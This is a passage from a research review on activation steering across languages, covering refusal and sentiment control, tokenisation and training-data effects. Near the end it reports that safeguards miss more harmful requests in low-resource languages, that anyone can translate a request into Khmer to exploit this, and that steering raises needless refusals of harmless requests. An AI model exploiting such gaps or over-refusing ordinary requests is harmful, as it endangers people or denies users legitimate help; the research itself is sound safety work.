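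The method also worked on IndoSafety, where the unsteered models refused 6–16% of harmful requests. Steering raised this to 68% in Qwen2.5, 89% in Gemma-2 and 60% in Llama. Many of the requests concern privacy, misinformation or local sensitivities, and the models may not have learned to refuse these in any language. Scarce text alone does not explain the low unsteered rates, because the test includes formal Indonesian, which makes up a large share of the web.

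### Failures that remain

After steering, the models still failed to refuse about a third of the harmful requests in the six low-resource languages. Aziz and colleagues separated the requests that the classifier had missed from those that it had flagged but the models still did not refuse.

| Model | Classifier missed the request | Flagged and steered, but not refused |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 | 32.2% | 67.8% |
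| Gemma-2 | 93.7% | 6.3% |
| Llama-3.1 | 49.7% | 50.3% |

A better classifier or threshold could correct most of the remaining errors in Gemma-2, but not in Qwen2.5. Qwen2.5's classifier flagged 83.6% of harmful Amharic requests, but the model did not refuse most of those flagged, even after the push. This resembles the imaginary language in which the concept is easy to read but does not change the output.

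Part of the problem may be that the models write low-resource languages poorly. Oppong and colleagues saw Qwen2.5 produce corrupted Amharic script and switch to Chinese or Japanese. Aziz and colleagues' judge counts such text as a non-refusal unless it clearly declines, so some of these failures may be garbled attempts to answer or even to refuse. Native speakers could sort the Amharic answers into refusals, useful harmful help and unusable text. If most were unusable, the steering would have failed because the model writes Amharic poorly, not because it lacks a refusal mechanism.

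If a model writes well enough in a low-resource language but does not refuse harmful requests in it, the model may need safety training in more languages. *Multilingual Refusal Alignment for Safer Large Language Models* (2026) found that training a model to refuse in English alone was not enough, even for European languages.

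## Whether uneven training data explains the weaker control

More safety training in a language would help only if a lack of it is what weakens control there. Low-resource languages are also short of ordinary text, and models often write them badly. One explanation starts with the shortage of text:

1. The pretraining data, from which a model first learns to predict tokens, contains little text in the language.
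2. The model therefore meets a concept such as flattery in few contexts in that language.
3. Its hidden states separate texts with the concept from texts without it less clearly, and the concept direction is shorter.
4. Adding the direction then changes the output less.

Researchers have tested these links separately, some by experiment and others only through correlations.

### From little text to weak directions

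For models that are already trained, the evidence is correlational, like the relationship between a language's share of the web and the length of its Assistant Axis. Testing whether training data causes the difference requires changing the data. Harrasse, Draye and colleagues (2025) did this in *Tracing Multilingual Representations in LLMs with Cross-Layer Transcoders* by training small models of about 178 million parameters on English, German, French, Arabic and Chinese. They lowered the English share of the text from 90% to 20% and split the rest equally, so each of the other four languages made up between 2.5% and 20%.

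They broke each model's activity into features and measured how evenly a feature responds to the five languages. If p₁ to p₅ are the languages' shares of the texts that activate the feature, its entropy is

H = −(p₁ log p₁ + … + p₅ log p₅)

The entropy score is scaled so that a feature that responds to only one language scores 0 and one that responds equally to all five scores 1. Scores were highest in the middle layers for every training mix, and also in a model trained without English. A language with 2.5% of the training text can therefore still be represented in the shared space. But 2.5% is 25 times the usual limit for a low-resource language, and entropy does not measure how well a feature separates positive from negative examples.

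Harrasse and colleagues also trained a model further on Arabic, Chinese or German. The features that changed most were in the late layers, where they became longer and raised the probability of words in the language of the further training. This is the most direct experimental evidence that more text lengthens a model's internal directions, although these directions are individual features, not differences of means. Further training on English would show whether the lengthening depends on the model having been weak in the language.

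*Crosscoding Through Time* (2025) studied checkpoints of BLOOM, a multilingual model, saved at different points in training. It found that early checkpoints had separate features for some grammatical roles in different languages, such as a detector for main verbs in English. These later merged into features that work across languages. But every language gains text as training goes on, so comparing checkpoints alone cannot separate the effect of more text in one language from the effect of the whole model's progress.

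Another approach is to train a separate model for each language, so that no language competes with English. In *Cross-Lingual Alignment Without Joint Training*, Zhou, Salhan and colleagues (2026) found that, after a rotation, hidden states from such models match better when the models had more data, were larger, or had learned more closely related languages. They present this as a correlation. They also tested causation by rotating a hidden state from an English model and inserting it into a German one. On questions of fact, the German model then usually gave the English model's answer.

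The amount of text in a language may matter more than its share of the training data. *Revisiting Multilingual Data Mixtures in Language Model Pretraining* (2025) trained models with 1.1 and 3 billion parameters on 25 to 400 languages and found no significant drop in performance from adding languages. Mixing English with other languages did not necessarily harm performance in either, as long as each language had enough tokens. A share of 0.05% is 5 billion tokens in a training set of 10 trillion, but only 100 million in one of 200 billion.

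Low-resource languages also have few translated texts, which might keep a model from connecting them to English. Leino and Tiedemann (2026), in *On the limited utility of parallel data for learning shared multilingual representations*, tested this with four models trained on English and Finnish, varying the share of translated sentence pairs from 0% to 5%. The pairs may have sped up the matching of the two languages early in training, but they made little difference by the end. A shortage of translations is therefore an unlikely cause of weak directions. But all four models were trained on about 40 billion tokens of Finnish, so the result may not hold for a language with far less data.

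### How much text a direction needs

*Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* followed four traits (evil, sycophancy, impoliteness and humour) through 17 checkpoints of OLMo-3-7B, an open model. At each checkpoint, the researchers extracted a persona vector for each trait and steered that checkpoint with it. They set the steering strength as a fraction of the average hidden-state norm, so growth in the hidden states could not distort the comparison.

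Usable steering vectors appeared within the first 0.22% of pretraining. Steering towards evil reached its full effect after about 12 billion tokens, but steering towards humour had barely emerged by the end of pretraining. The earliest vectors could steer the finished model, even though their cosine similarity to the final vectors was only about 0.3.

A model thus needs only a tiny fraction of its training data to learn a common trait, but 12 billion tokens is still more than many languages have. The 5 billion tokens in the example above would be too few if the model had to learn every trait in a language from text in that language alone. A multilingual model may not have to, since it can use what it learned from other languages. The study used English prompts, and its results were broadly similar when it repeated the analysis on Apertus-8B, a multilingual model. The same checkpoints could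 be used to find when each trait becomes steerable in other languages.

The study also provides evidence against a simple link between competence and control. At some early checkpoints, the model seldom expressed a trait when told to, yet vectors from its few successful answers steered as strongly as those from later checkpoints. Apertus was easier to steer towards humour than OLMo-3, although it also seldom produced humour on request until late in training. However, the method requires some coherent text, so it cannot show what happens when a model can barely write the language.

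### From weak directions to weak steering

A difference of means is the average of the differences between paired examples. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* measured the cosine between each pair's difference and this average for 36 English datasets with 250 pairs each. Steering worked best for the datasets whose differences pointed in the most similar directions. In the least steerable datasets, many differences were scattered or even perpendicular to the average.

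Scattered differences also produce a short direction. Suppose that each difference dᵢ has length 1 and m is their average. The average cosine between the differences and m is then

mean(dᵢ · m) / ‖m‖ = (m · m) / ‖m‖ = ‖m‖

An average cosine of 0.4 means that the direction is 0.4 times as long as a single difference. If a concept appeared in few contexts in the training data, the model's hidden states may represent it differently from one sentence to the next. This inconsistency would explain the weak separation, short directions and weak steering. But the evidence is a correlation across datasets, and the study did not compare languages.

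The length of a concept direction alone is a poor explanation for weaker control, because an experimenter can multiply a short direction by a larger number. *Multilingual Idioms in Sentences and Conversations Across High-, Medium-, and Low-Resource Languages* (2026) found directions about five to seven times as long in a Qwen model as in a Llama model, and Qwen responded more strongly at the same multiplier, as one would expect without an adjustment for length. For figures of speech, Liu and colleagues adjusted the strength to each language's hidden states, and control in Bengali remained weak.

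A closer match between languages does not guarantee a benefit either. In *Alignment without Transfer*, von Rad, Stenetorp and Lu (2026) trained 39 one-billion-parameter models, varying only how the tokeniser divides its vocabulary between languages. A fairer division made the models' representations of translations much more alike in the early and middle layers. Yet the effect of training on a second language, measured by how well the model predicts text in the first, stayed within about half a percentage point of the average. The experiment tested prediction rather than steering, but it changed the similarity directly, which studies of finished models cannot do.

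### Pretraining text, safety training and competence

Little pretraining text, little instruction and safety training, and poor general competence usually occur together. They are also not fully separate, since a shortage of text is one reason why a model writes a language badly. But they predict different patterns of weak control:

| Main cause | Sentiment in a base model | Refusal in a chat model | One-word verdicts |
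|---|---|---|---|
| Little pretraining text | Weaker | Weaker | Weaker |
| Little instruction and safety training | No effect | Weaker | Possibly weaker |
| Difficulty writing the language | Weaker | Weaker | Little effect |

Sentiment control was weaker in low-resource languages in all three base models that Laurent and colleagues tested. These models have had no instruction or safety training, so having less of that training in low-resource languages cannot be the whole explanation. On syllogisms, where the model only had to state a verdict, steering nearly always produced the right verdict once the classifier had chosen the right class. This suggests that difficulty writing the language accounts for some of the loss of control on other tasks.

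Chinese allows a cleaner comparison because some developers emphasize it more in training than others. The table shows how often Laurent and colleagues successfully steered sentiment with the direction derived from English words.

| Base model | English | Chinese | Chinese relative to English |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3 | 95.0% | 86.8% | 91% |
| Qwen-3 | 44.5% | 53.4% | 120% |
| Llama-3.2 | 66.4% | 34.3% | 52% |

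Only Qwen-3 does better in Chinese than in English. All three models had the same word list, prompts and judge, so an unusually easy Chinese translation or a lenient judge would have raised the Chinese figure in all of them and can't explain the difference. The likely reason is Qwen-3's specialisation in Chinese, which supports the idea that pretraining has an effect, although the models' vocabularies also differ. This evidence is also about emphasis among well-resourced languages, not real scarcity. In Qwen3-32B, the Chinese Assistant Axis was the longest of all but matched the English one poorly, so more text may strengthen a direction without making it more like the English one.

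Training after pretraining matters for refusal, since Aziz and colleagues' models did not refuse reliably in formal Indonesian despite plentiful text. Gemma-2 also refused more than twice as many harmful requests in Swahili as Llama-3.1 did, though both developers had the same amount of Swahili available on the web. Gemma-2 may have had more safety training in Swahili or been trained on more Swahili text, but developers rarely publish either figure.

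Comparisons between languages with similar resources can also mislead. Qwen2.5 refused much more often in Yoruba than in Amharic, but most of its Yoruba refusals had little to do with harm, so the gap may not reflect a difference in safety training.

The OLMo-3 checkpoints allow training stages to be compared within one model. Persona vectors from pretraining still steered the finished chat model, so later training had not replaced the directions, but it did change how strongly the model responded to them. Training on example answers weakened only steering towards impoliteness. The next stage, which trains the model to prefer some answers over others, weakened steering towards evil and sycophancy.

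A shortage of pretraining text in Swahili should make a model harder to steer towards evil in that language. But if developers do preference training mostly in English, the resulting shortage in Swahili should make steering towards evil easier there, because less of the suppression of evil would have reached Swahili. Either shortage should make the model harder to steer towards refusal.

### Moving one language's hidden states towards another's

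Adding a constant vector should recover some of the lost ability if a language's hidden states are merely in the wrong place, but it could not supply a skill the model never learned. In *Improving Multilingual Language Models by Aligning Representations through Steering*, Mahmoud, Semage and colleagues (2025) moved hidden states for other languages towards English. For one version, they chose the vector that minimised the squared distance between the hidden states of a text and those of its English translation. For the other, they trained the vector to make English answers more likely and answers in the other language less likely. The table shows average accuracy over ten languages in Aya23-8B.

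| Task | Unsteered | Distance vector | Preference vector | Google Translate into English |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| School mathematics | 32.6 | 35.7 | 38.6 | 37.6 |
| Cause and effect | 81.6 | 81.6 | 86.1 | 83.9 |
| Inference between sentences | 49.9 | 50.5 | 58.5 | 52.4 |
| School exams | 46.9 | 47.4 | 52.7 | 49.4 |
| General knowledge | 45.3 | 47.6 | 49.0 | 50.7 |

The distance vector is the most direct test of the idea that hidden states are misplaced, and it improved results by only 0 to 3.1 points, compared with 3.7 to 8.6 for the preference vector. Some of that extra gain may come from learning how to answer such questions, because the vectors worked best on data similar to their training data.

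Mahmoud and colleagues also found that hidden states for high-resource languages resemble English ones more closely than those for languages such as Thai, Bengali and Telugu. They attribute this largely to the amount of pretraining text, but the evidence is a correlation. Vectors from one language helped another less when the two languages' hidden states were less alike. They tested this transfer only on six pairs of high-resource languages, such as French to Spanish.

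Kirtane and Huang (2026), in *Language Steering for Multilingual In-Context Learning*, moved hidden states the other way, from English toward another language. Their prompts contained solved examples in English followed by a question in the other language. They computed the average difference between hidden states for that language and for English, and in most tests added it only to the hidden states of the English examples. Across 19 languages, three models and three tasks, average accuracy rose in every combination of model and task.

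In Llama-3.1-8B, accuracy on school mathematics rose from 61.0% to 65.9%, compared with 68.2% when the examples were in the language of the question. Swahili gained 9.5 points and Basque 4.8. Japanese gained nothing, because no setting improved results on the validation questions. Spanish lost 1.2 points, or one question, since the percentages imply 84 questions per language.

Random vectors of the same length raised the average to 62.4%, so about 1.4 points of the 4.9-point gain did not depend on using the right language's vector. Vectors from the most similar other language gave 63.6%, and those from the least similar gave 62.1%, slightly less than random ones. The language's own vector therefore has a specific effect, but steering studies need random controls to isolate it.

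Mahmoud and colleagues improved accuracy by moving hidden states towards English, while Kirtane and Huang did so by moving them away from it. Moving towards English is therefore not always best. In Kirtane and Huang's experiment, the benefit may come from making the examples and the question more alike.

A third intervention tries to transfer reasoning skill between languages without changing the language the model is using. Song, Hwang and colleagues (2026), in *Enhancing Low-Resource Language Reasoning via High-Resource Language Feature Transfer*, looked for problems that a model solved in English or Spanish but not in Thai, Korean, Swahili or Vietnamese. They collected features that were prominent in the successful solutions but never in the failed ones, and discarded the most frequent half. They then added the remaining features, up to the 90th percentile, while the model solved problems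 in the weaker language.

This closed between 1% and 69% of the gap in accuracy. In a control experiment with Gemma-2-9B, the chosen features did better than random ones in Korean (52.4% against 46.8%) and slightly better in Thai, but slightly worse in Vietnamese (51.8% against 52.3%). Removing the chosen features reduced accuracy in English more than removing random ones did, which suggests that the model uses them there. The results may slightly overstate the improvement, because Song and colleagues chose the features using correct answers from the same benchmarks.

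### Why better answers are only indirect evidence

These experiments show that models have abilities that they use less reliably in some languages, but not that the same intervention would make a sentiment or refusal direction work better. A language vector could help a model understand a Swahili question without making it any easier to steer towards cheerfulness.

The tasks also lack much of what makes steering difficult. In Kirtane and Huang's mathematics test, the solved examples contained English reasoning even when the question was in Swahili, so a correct answer did not require fluent Swahili. But when a model is steered to express a sentiment in Swahili, the sentiment has to appear in the Swahili text.

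Gains in accuracy also depend on how accurate the model was before steering. *Multilingual Idioms* found that steering helped most in low-resource languages, the opposite of the pattern for sentiment. It suggests this is because accuracy in high-resource languages was already close to its maximum.

The choice of measure can also change the ranking. In Song and colleagues' results, steering raised scores by similar averages, about 2.5 points in Swahili and 2.4 in Vietnamese. Measured by the share of the gap closed, it appears to work much better in Vietnamese (10% to 69%) than in Swahili (1% to 26%). The gap was larger in Swahili, and the two languages' tests only partly overlapped.

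To test directly whether misplaced hidden states cause the weak control, researchers could steer sentiment in Swahili at several strengths, with and without an added language vector. If misplaced states are the cause, steering at the same strength should change sentiment more when the vector is added.

### Errors that follow the same pattern

A language's share of Common Crawl is only a rough proxy for how much of that language a model was trained on. Random errors in the proxy would weaken its correlation with steering. But languages with a larger web share also tend to have better translation, a better vocabulary and better automatic judges, any of which could strengthen the correlation even if the amount of text isn't the cause. Papers also label languages differently. Song and colleagues call all four of their target languages lower-resource, but by Yoo and colleagues' thresholds only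 Swahili is low-resource, and Vietnamese is high-resource.

Translation quality can have a larger effect than steering. When Mahmoud and colleagues translated school exams into English for Aya23-8B, accuracy was 49.4% with Google Translate and 26.5% with the open-source system NLLB. Poor translation into a low-resource language could damage the examples used to find a direction and the prompts used to test it. Laurent and colleagues note that their English sentiment ratings may not fit Javanese ideas of politeness and positivity, so a text rated as a failure could succeed by Javanese standards.

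An unreliable judge makes steering look weaker than it is. Suppose that a judge recognises a share s of the texts that express a concept and wrongly accepts a share f of the others. If steering raises the true share of such texts from p₀ to p₁, then

measured rise = (s − f)(p₁ − p₀)

If a judge is right 97% of the time for both kinds of text, s − f is 0.94, and a true rise of 40 points appears as 38. At 78%, s − f is 0.56 and the same rise appears as 22. Human readers agreed with GPT-4.1 at these rates in English and Javanese, respectively. That check used three labels, so the formula applies only roughly, but the example shows how judge errors could create a sizeable gap between languages where steering works equally well.

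### An experiment that could separate the causes

The most informative experiment would make a well-resourced language artificially scarce in the training data. Researchers could train several models on the same total amount of text, with German making up 0.01%, 0.1%, 1% or 10% of it, and keep the tokeniser and everything else constant. Good German judges, native speakers and carefully written examples would be available for every model, so translation and judging errors would not vary with the amount of German text.

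The researchers would then give each model two versions of instruction and safety training, one with German examples and one without. At several checkpoints, they would extract directions for sentiment, refusal and a persona trait from both English and German. They would measure separation and length, and steer German text at strengths matched to its hidden states. They would also ask for each behaviour in the prompt to see what the model can write without steering.

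If scarce text is the cause, steering should weaken as the German share of the training text falls, even in the base models. If safety training is the cause, steering should differ little between the base models, and German safety examples should restore control over refusal. To hold general ability in German constant, the researchers could compare checkpoints from different models that predict German text equally well. Any remaining difference in steering would have to come from something else.

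A first version of the experiment could use existing models. Harrasse and colleagues have released models trained on different shares of English, and concept directions from them would show whether separation and length change with that share. *Copy First, Translate Later* (2026) describes a model with 200 checkpoints whose training data was half English, with the other half split equally among eight languages. If steering still works better in Spanish than in Japanese in that model, the share of training text cannot be the reason. Both projects use languages with far more text than Swahili or Bashkir, so testing the lowest German shares would still require training new models.

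## Sparse vocabulary and words split into many tokens

Words in a low-resource language occur only a few times in the training text, so the model has little evidence of what they mean. The tokeniser also has few tokens for whole words of the language, so it splits most words into pieces. These problems usually occur together but have different remedies. A different vocabulary could reduce the splitting without any added text, but learning what rare words mean requires more text.

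### How tokenisers split words

Most language models use byte-pair encoding to split text into tokens. It starts with a sample of text and a vocabulary of single characters or bytes. It finds the pair of neighbouring tokens that occurs most often, adds the joined pair to the vocabulary, and repeats this until the vocabulary reaches a set size. Frequent words end up as single tokens, while rare words remain split into several tokens.

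Suppose a sample contains the English word "water" 10,000 times and its Swahili equivalent, "maji", five times. A few merges turn "water" into one token. The letters "m" and "a" also merge early, because they begin "make" and "many". But "j" and "i" seldom occur together, so "maji" becomes "ma", "j" and "i". Text in languages with their own scripts can be split even more, because a single Tamil letter takes three bytes and may need more than one token.

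A tokeniser with a largely English vocabulary would give each word of "The children are reading books" one token. It might split the Swahili translation, "Watoto wanasoma vitabu", into seven: "Wat", "oto", "wan", "as", "oma", "vit" and "abu". This split is only an illustration, and the actual pieces depend on the tokeniser. The Swahili sentence has a fertility (tokens per word) of 2.3, compared with 1 in English. Yet it has only 1.4 times as many tokens, because it uses three words where English uses five. For example, "wanasoma" means "are reading". Fertility therefore exaggerates the difference for languages with long, complex words, and token counts for translated sentences give a fairer comparison.

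Laurent and colleagues report such counts for the neutral prompts in their sentiment experiment. The table shows the average number of tokens per prompt.

| Language | Gemma-3 | Qwen-3 | Llama-3.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 8.5 | 8.5 | 8.5 |
| Chinese | 8.0 | 7.6 | 9.8 |
| Indonesian | 9.4 | 12.6 | 12.5 |
| Japanese | 9.8 | 12.4 | 13.4 |
| German | 10.8 | 12.4 | 12.4 |
| Estonian | 11.8 | 13.4 | 13.3 |
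| Sundanese | 12.5 | 15.2 | 15.0 |
| Javanese | 12.6 | 14.5 | 14.4 |
| Basque | 13.5 | 15.6 | 15.4 |
| Hausa | 13.7 | 15.2 | 15.5 |
| Icelandic | 15.1 | 17.6 | 17.4 |

A Javanese prompt needs 48% more tokens than its English original in Gemma-3 and 69% more in Llama-3.2. Icelandic needs the most tokens in every model but is not among the study's low-resource languages, so the ranking of languages by token count does not simply follow how much text each has.

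### How early layers assemble a word

A model has to combine the tokens "Libert" and "arian" to get the meaning of "Libertarian", a step called detokenisation. *Weight-based Analysis of Detokenization in Language Models* (2025) traces the term to work from 2022 that found neurons responding to "Libertarian" in a model's first layers.

In *Inside the LLM Word Factory*, Busigin and Pinter (2026) took English words that are single tokens in Llama 2 7B and forced the tokeniser to split them. Near the end of the model, they compared the hidden state at the last piece with the hidden state of the intact word. The cosine similarity was 0.91 for "poor", split into "po" and "or", but only 0.48 for "error", split into "err" and "or".

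Both words end in the same piece, so the difference must come from the piece before it. The researchers copied the output of one layer's attention heads from the "poor" run into the "error" run, and repeated this for thousands of such pairs. Copying at layer 1, the second of the model's 32 layers, closed 53% of the gap between the failed and the successful word.

When the two words shared a beginning instead, as in "fo" + "lder" and "fo" + "od", copying the attention output closed only 1% of the gap. Copying the output of the feed-forward block, which transforms each token's hidden state separately, closed 53%. Attention therefore brings information about the earlier piece to the last one, and the feed-forward block combines the two.

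Words split into more tokens take more layers to process. The last token contained most of the information needed to recover the whole word by layer 2 for two-token words and by layer 6 for six-token words. The same two steps occurred in all 12 models that Busigin and Pinter tested, though some models took up to ten layers. In BLOOM, the process spread over more layers as the number of tokens grew.

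This delay should matter little for concept directions from the middle layers, such as the Assistant Axis at layer 32 of 64, but it could affect interventions in early layers. Aziz and colleagues steered refusal in Llama-3.1 at layer 10, where the model may not yet have combined the tokens of some words.

### When assembly fails

In *From Tokens to Words*, Kaplan, Oren and colleagues (2024) studied words that the tokeniser normally splits into several tokens. They took the hidden state of a word's last token from Llama2-7B, inserted it into a prompt that asks the model to repeat a word, and checked whether the model wrote the whole word. This worked with the hidden state from at least one layer for 77.4% of the words, and with none for the other 22.6%.

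Splitting alone does not seem to cause such failures. When Kaplan and colleagues artificially split common words that have their own tokens, the last piece matched the original word in at least one layer in 93.2% of cases. The model can therefore usually recover common words even from unfamiliar pieces. The lower figure for naturally split words is consistent with rarity being the greater obstacle, but it comes from a different test, in which the model had to repeat the word by generating several tokens.

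The model can still fail on a common word if the split is unlucky, as with "error". Busigin and Pinter also found that the model continues normally after "ad" + "vanced" but not after "advance" + "d". In the second case it predicts "raft" and "iet", apparently treating the "d" as the start of a new word. Unlike in these artificial cases, the tokeniser usually splits a given Swahili word the same way each time, so the model has been trained on those pieces. But the word appears far less often in the training data than "advanced" does.

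How well a model handles a rare word depends on how it assembles the word from its tokens. Kaplan and colleagues think the model retrieves words from an inner lexicon stored in its feed-forward blocks. If so, it might fail entirely on a word that occurred too rarely to enter the lexicon. Busigin and Pinter argue that the model doesn't retrieve separate entries. When they gradually scaled the feed-forward output at layer 1, the match with the intact word changed smoothly, with no threshold at which the word appeared. If they are right, a model could partly work out a rare word from familiar pieces. Both studies used English, so neither shows how often assembly fails in a low-resource language.

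### Reading the last token or averaging all of them

A model processes text from left to right, so only the last piece of a word can represent the whole word. In "un" + "h" + "appiness", the hidden state of "un" is the same as it would be at the start of "united". Averaging the hidden states of all the pieces mixes these ambiguous early states into the word's representation.

Suppose that a word has n pieces and that positive and negative words differ only at the last one, by a vector d. The difference between the averages is then

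(0 + … + 0 + d) / n = d / n

The direction keeps its angle but becomes shorter as n grows. Laurent and colleagues average over the pieces of each word, so this could partly explain why their Javanese direction is short, but it cannot explain the whole difference. In Llama-3.2, the English direction has a norm just below 24, while the Javanese norm stays below 5. If Javanese words have 1.7 times as many pieces as English words, as the prompts do, averaging would shorten a norm of 24 only to about 14. Explaining the whole difference would require almost five times as many pieces in the Javanese entries as in the English ones. Earlier pieces usually also contribute to the meaning, which reduces the shortening.

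Reading only the last token avoids this problem but introduces others. If the model has not combined the tokens into a word, the last token's hidden state represents only a fragment. In a language that adds endings to words, it may mainly represent grammar. Laurent and colleagues chose averaging because earlier work had found that the last token does not reliably represent sentiment in models such as Llama. That finding is compatible with Kaplan and colleagues' results, since a hidden state can identify a word without clearly representing its sentiment. Extracting directions both ways from the same Javanese words would show how much the choice matters.

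### Steering text that has more tokens

Laurent and colleagues add the direction at every generation step, so they add it more often in a language that needs more tokens for the same content. In Gemma-3, this means adding it about 12.6 times in Javanese and 8.5 times in English for a sentence as long as the average prompt.

Many of the extra pushes fall inside words, where they can do little good. Once a model has written "ab" and "hor", the next piece is almost certainly "rence". By Shafran and Geva's formula, a small push barely changes a probability close to 1. A strong push might change it enough to produce a non-word. Laurent and colleagues saw non-words when they raised the strength, though a mismatch in size would also produce them.

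Splitting words into pieces can also make the start of a word harder to steer. An English direction can raise the probability of a whole-word token such as "wonderful". In a language without such tokens, steering has to raise the probability of a first piece that may also begin many unrelated words. Steering only at the first piece of each word would equalise the number of pushes per word and so help to separate its effect from that of ambiguous first pieces.

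Token limits also favour English. Laurent and colleagues stopped each continuation after 128 tokens. In Llama-3.2, that is about 15 times the length of an average English prompt but only seven times the length of an Icelandic one, so Icelandic continuations have less room to express a sentiment.

### Rare, borrowed and ambiguous words in word lists

A word list gives the model no context, so the model has to build each entry's meaning from its tokens alone. Machine translation can also turn a common English word into one that speakers rarely use. When the model fails to build an entry's meaning, that entry adds noise to the average but little sentiment, so failed entries could also shorten a direction. To reduce the norm of 14 in the example above to 5, nearly two-thirds of the Javanese entries would have to contribute nothing, and nobody has measured the actual share.

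Words spelled the same in several languages cause another difficulty. Laurent and colleagues removed entries from their pooled list that were strongly positive in one language and strongly negative in another. English "gift" and German "Gift", which means poison, would count if the comparison ignores capital letters. When the ratings agreed, they kept only the first occurrence. If they processed the languages in the order they list them, words shared with English or Indonesian would be dropped from the Javanese and Sundanese lists, and the lists for these two smaller languages would shrink.

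This filter does not catch words with several meanings within one language, or borrowed words whose emotional tone differs from that of the English original. In both cases the model's hidden state may be accurate while the label is wrong, so a better tokeniser would not help.

### Do more tokens predict weaker control?

Across Laurent and colleagues' 11 languages, steering with the pooled direction succeeded less often in those whose prompts had more tokens. The rank correlations are −0.74 in Gemma-3, −0.79 in Qwen-3 and −0.73 in Llama-3.2. But English and the other large languages have both short prompts and plenty of text, so either prompt length or the amount of text could explain this pattern.

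Among the five languages with the most tokens (Icelandic, Hausa, Basque, Javanese and Sundanese), the relationship reverses, and more tokens go with better steering. The rank correlation is 0.9 in Gemma-3 and Llama-3.2 and 0.5 in Qwen-3. Five languages are too few for a firm conclusion, and many Gemma-3 failures in Javanese and Sundanese were texts in the wrong language. Still, splitting clearly doesn't explain why Javanese is harder to steer than Icelandic.

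Other comparisons support this. Indonesian prompts have 48% more tokens than English ones in Qwen-3, yet steering works about equally well in both languages. Gemma-3 and Llama-3.2 use the same number of tokens for English, but steering in English works much better with Gemma-3, so a better vocabulary cannot be the main reason for the difference.

#### The fertility control for the Assistant Axis

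Yoo and colleagues tested whether fertility could explain the differences between their persona directions, which they average over all the tokens of an answer. They measured fertility in tokens per character, because Chinese, Japanese, Thai and Burmese do not put spaces between words. On its own, higher fertility went with a shorter axis (ρ = −0.755) and a lower cosine with the English axis (ρ = −0.875). They then put fertility and a language's share of the web into the same regression:

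| Property of the axis | Coefficient of web share | Coefficient of fertility |
|---|---|---|
| Norm | 0.758 (p < 0.001) | Not significant (p = 0.544) |
| Cosine with English | 0.485 (p = 0.002) | −0.429 (p = 0.005) |

In the regression, fertility matters almost as much as web share for predicting the axis's angle, but it doesn't clearly help predict its length. Simple averaging over more pieces should have the opposite effect, shortening the axis without changing its angle.

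Chinese may contribute to the result for the angle. Its axis is unlike the English one despite its large web share, and it has many tokens per character because one character often stands for a syllable or a whole word, not because Chinese text is scarce. In the 26 languages that separate words with spaces, Yoo and colleagues could measure fertility as tokens per word instead. Controlling for fertility in these languages lowered the coefficient of web share from 0.828 to 0.649 for the angle and from 0.917 to 0.826 for the norm. Tokenisation could therefore account for about a fifth of the link between web share and the angle, and about a tenth of the link between web share and the norm. These figures are rough because fertility and web share are closely related.

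#### Evidence from mathematics

*Multilingual GSM-Symbolic* (Enevoldsen, Herchert and colleagues, 2026), a larger study, separates the factors that affect a model's ability, though not those that affect its steerability. It tested 46 configurations of open models on school mathematics problems in 15 languages, and estimated how much a one-standard-deviation rise in each factor changes the log-odds of a correct answer. The last column gives the resulting success rate for a problem that the model previously solved half the time.

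| Factor | Coefficient | Success rate, from 50% |
|---|---|---|
| Amount of web text in the language | 0.77 | 68% |
| Grammatical distance from English | −0.25 | 44% |
| Relative fertility | −0.04 (p = 0.19) | 49% |

Relative fertility compares a model's fertility in a language with the average of the other models in the same language. Its coefficient therefore measures only whether a model does worse in, for example, Marathi when its tokeniser splits Marathi more than the other models' tokenisers do. The effect was too small to distinguish from zero. In a second analysis, which left out whether the model's reasoning mode was on, it was slightly larger (−0.07) and statistically significant.

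Enevoldsen and colleagues did not use ordinary fertility because it correlates at 0.8 with grammatical distance from English, so the coefficient for distance includes the effects of both. Even if fertility accounted for that whole coefficient, its effect would be a third as large as that of web text. Its true effect could be larger, since languages with little text also have high fertility and the coefficient for web text may include some of fertility's effect.

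The gap between languages also grew during a solution. The coefficient for web text was 0.32 for using the right numbers from the problem, 0.45 for the intermediate results and 0.77 for the final answer. The small early gap is weak evidence against the explanation that models mainly fail to assemble the words of the question, since that failure might be expected to produce most of the gap at the start. The evidence is weak because a model can copy digits without understanding the words around them.

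### How much tokenisation can explain

Current evidence suggests that tokenisation explains a minor part of the gap in control. The strongest evidence for its role comes from the regression on the Assistant Axis, which linked tokenisation to the angle of concept directions. This fits von Rad and colleagues' finding that a fairer vocabulary brings languages' representations closer together. But neither result shows that better tokenisation would improve steering. The evidence that splitting words into many tokens shortens concept directions is weaker, and the comparison between Icelandic and Javanese counts against splitting as the main cause of failed steering.

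An experiment in English could settle much of this with little compute. Researchers could split the words of an English sentiment list into as many pieces as their Javanese equivalents, extract a direction from them, and compare it with the direction from intact words. They could then block whole-word sentiment tokens during steering, so that the model would have to write "wonderful" in pieces. The amount of English training text would stay the same, so any loss of control would come from the splitting. If splitting had little effect, the weaker control in Javanese would more likely come from the rarity of its words in the training text than from the number of pieces.

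## Whether representation-level control is fair across languages

For people who use a model in Amharic or Javanese, the effects of weak control matter more than the cause. A safeguard calibrated on English may miss more harmful requests in these languages, refuse more ordinary ones, or make the answers worse. Researchers have observed some of these problems and inferred others.

### What speakers may lose

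The clearest case of missed harmful requests comes from the classifier that Aziz and colleagues used to decide when to steer towards refusal. When they calibrated it only on ten high-resource languages, Llama-3.1 refused fewer harmful requests in all six low-resource languages than without steering. The refusal rate fell from 44.8% to 25.3% in Khmer and from 38.6% to 29.0% in Swahili. The method removes the harmfulness direction from any request the classifier considers harmless, so misclassifying a harmful request can cancel a refusal the model would otherwise have made. This affects more than Khmer speakers, since anyone can translate a request into Khmer before sending it.

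Steering has also increased needless refusals. In Yoruba, the same classifier raised Qwen2.5's refusals of harmful requests from 43.5% to 87.6%, but it also raised refusals of harmless ones from 39.8% to 48.4%. In Sinhala, the earlier steering method, CAST, raised Llama's refusals of harmless requests from 4.8% to 80.6% when it used the training data its developers released.

Laurent and colleagues also observed damaged text when they steered at high strengths. They did not report how often unsteered texts were in the right language, so it is less certain whether steering makes a model switch language.

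The assistant may be less stable, or activation capping may disturb it in ordinary conversations, but these are still only predictions. Yoo and colleagues measured where hidden states lie along the English axis, but they did not measure how often the assistant slips out of its persona in everyday Swahili conversations.

### When languages count as equally served

"Equal control" can mean at least four things:

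- Same intervention: every language gets the same direction, strength and threshold.
- Same success rate: the model refuses the same share of harmful requests in every language, or expresses a requested sentiment equally often.
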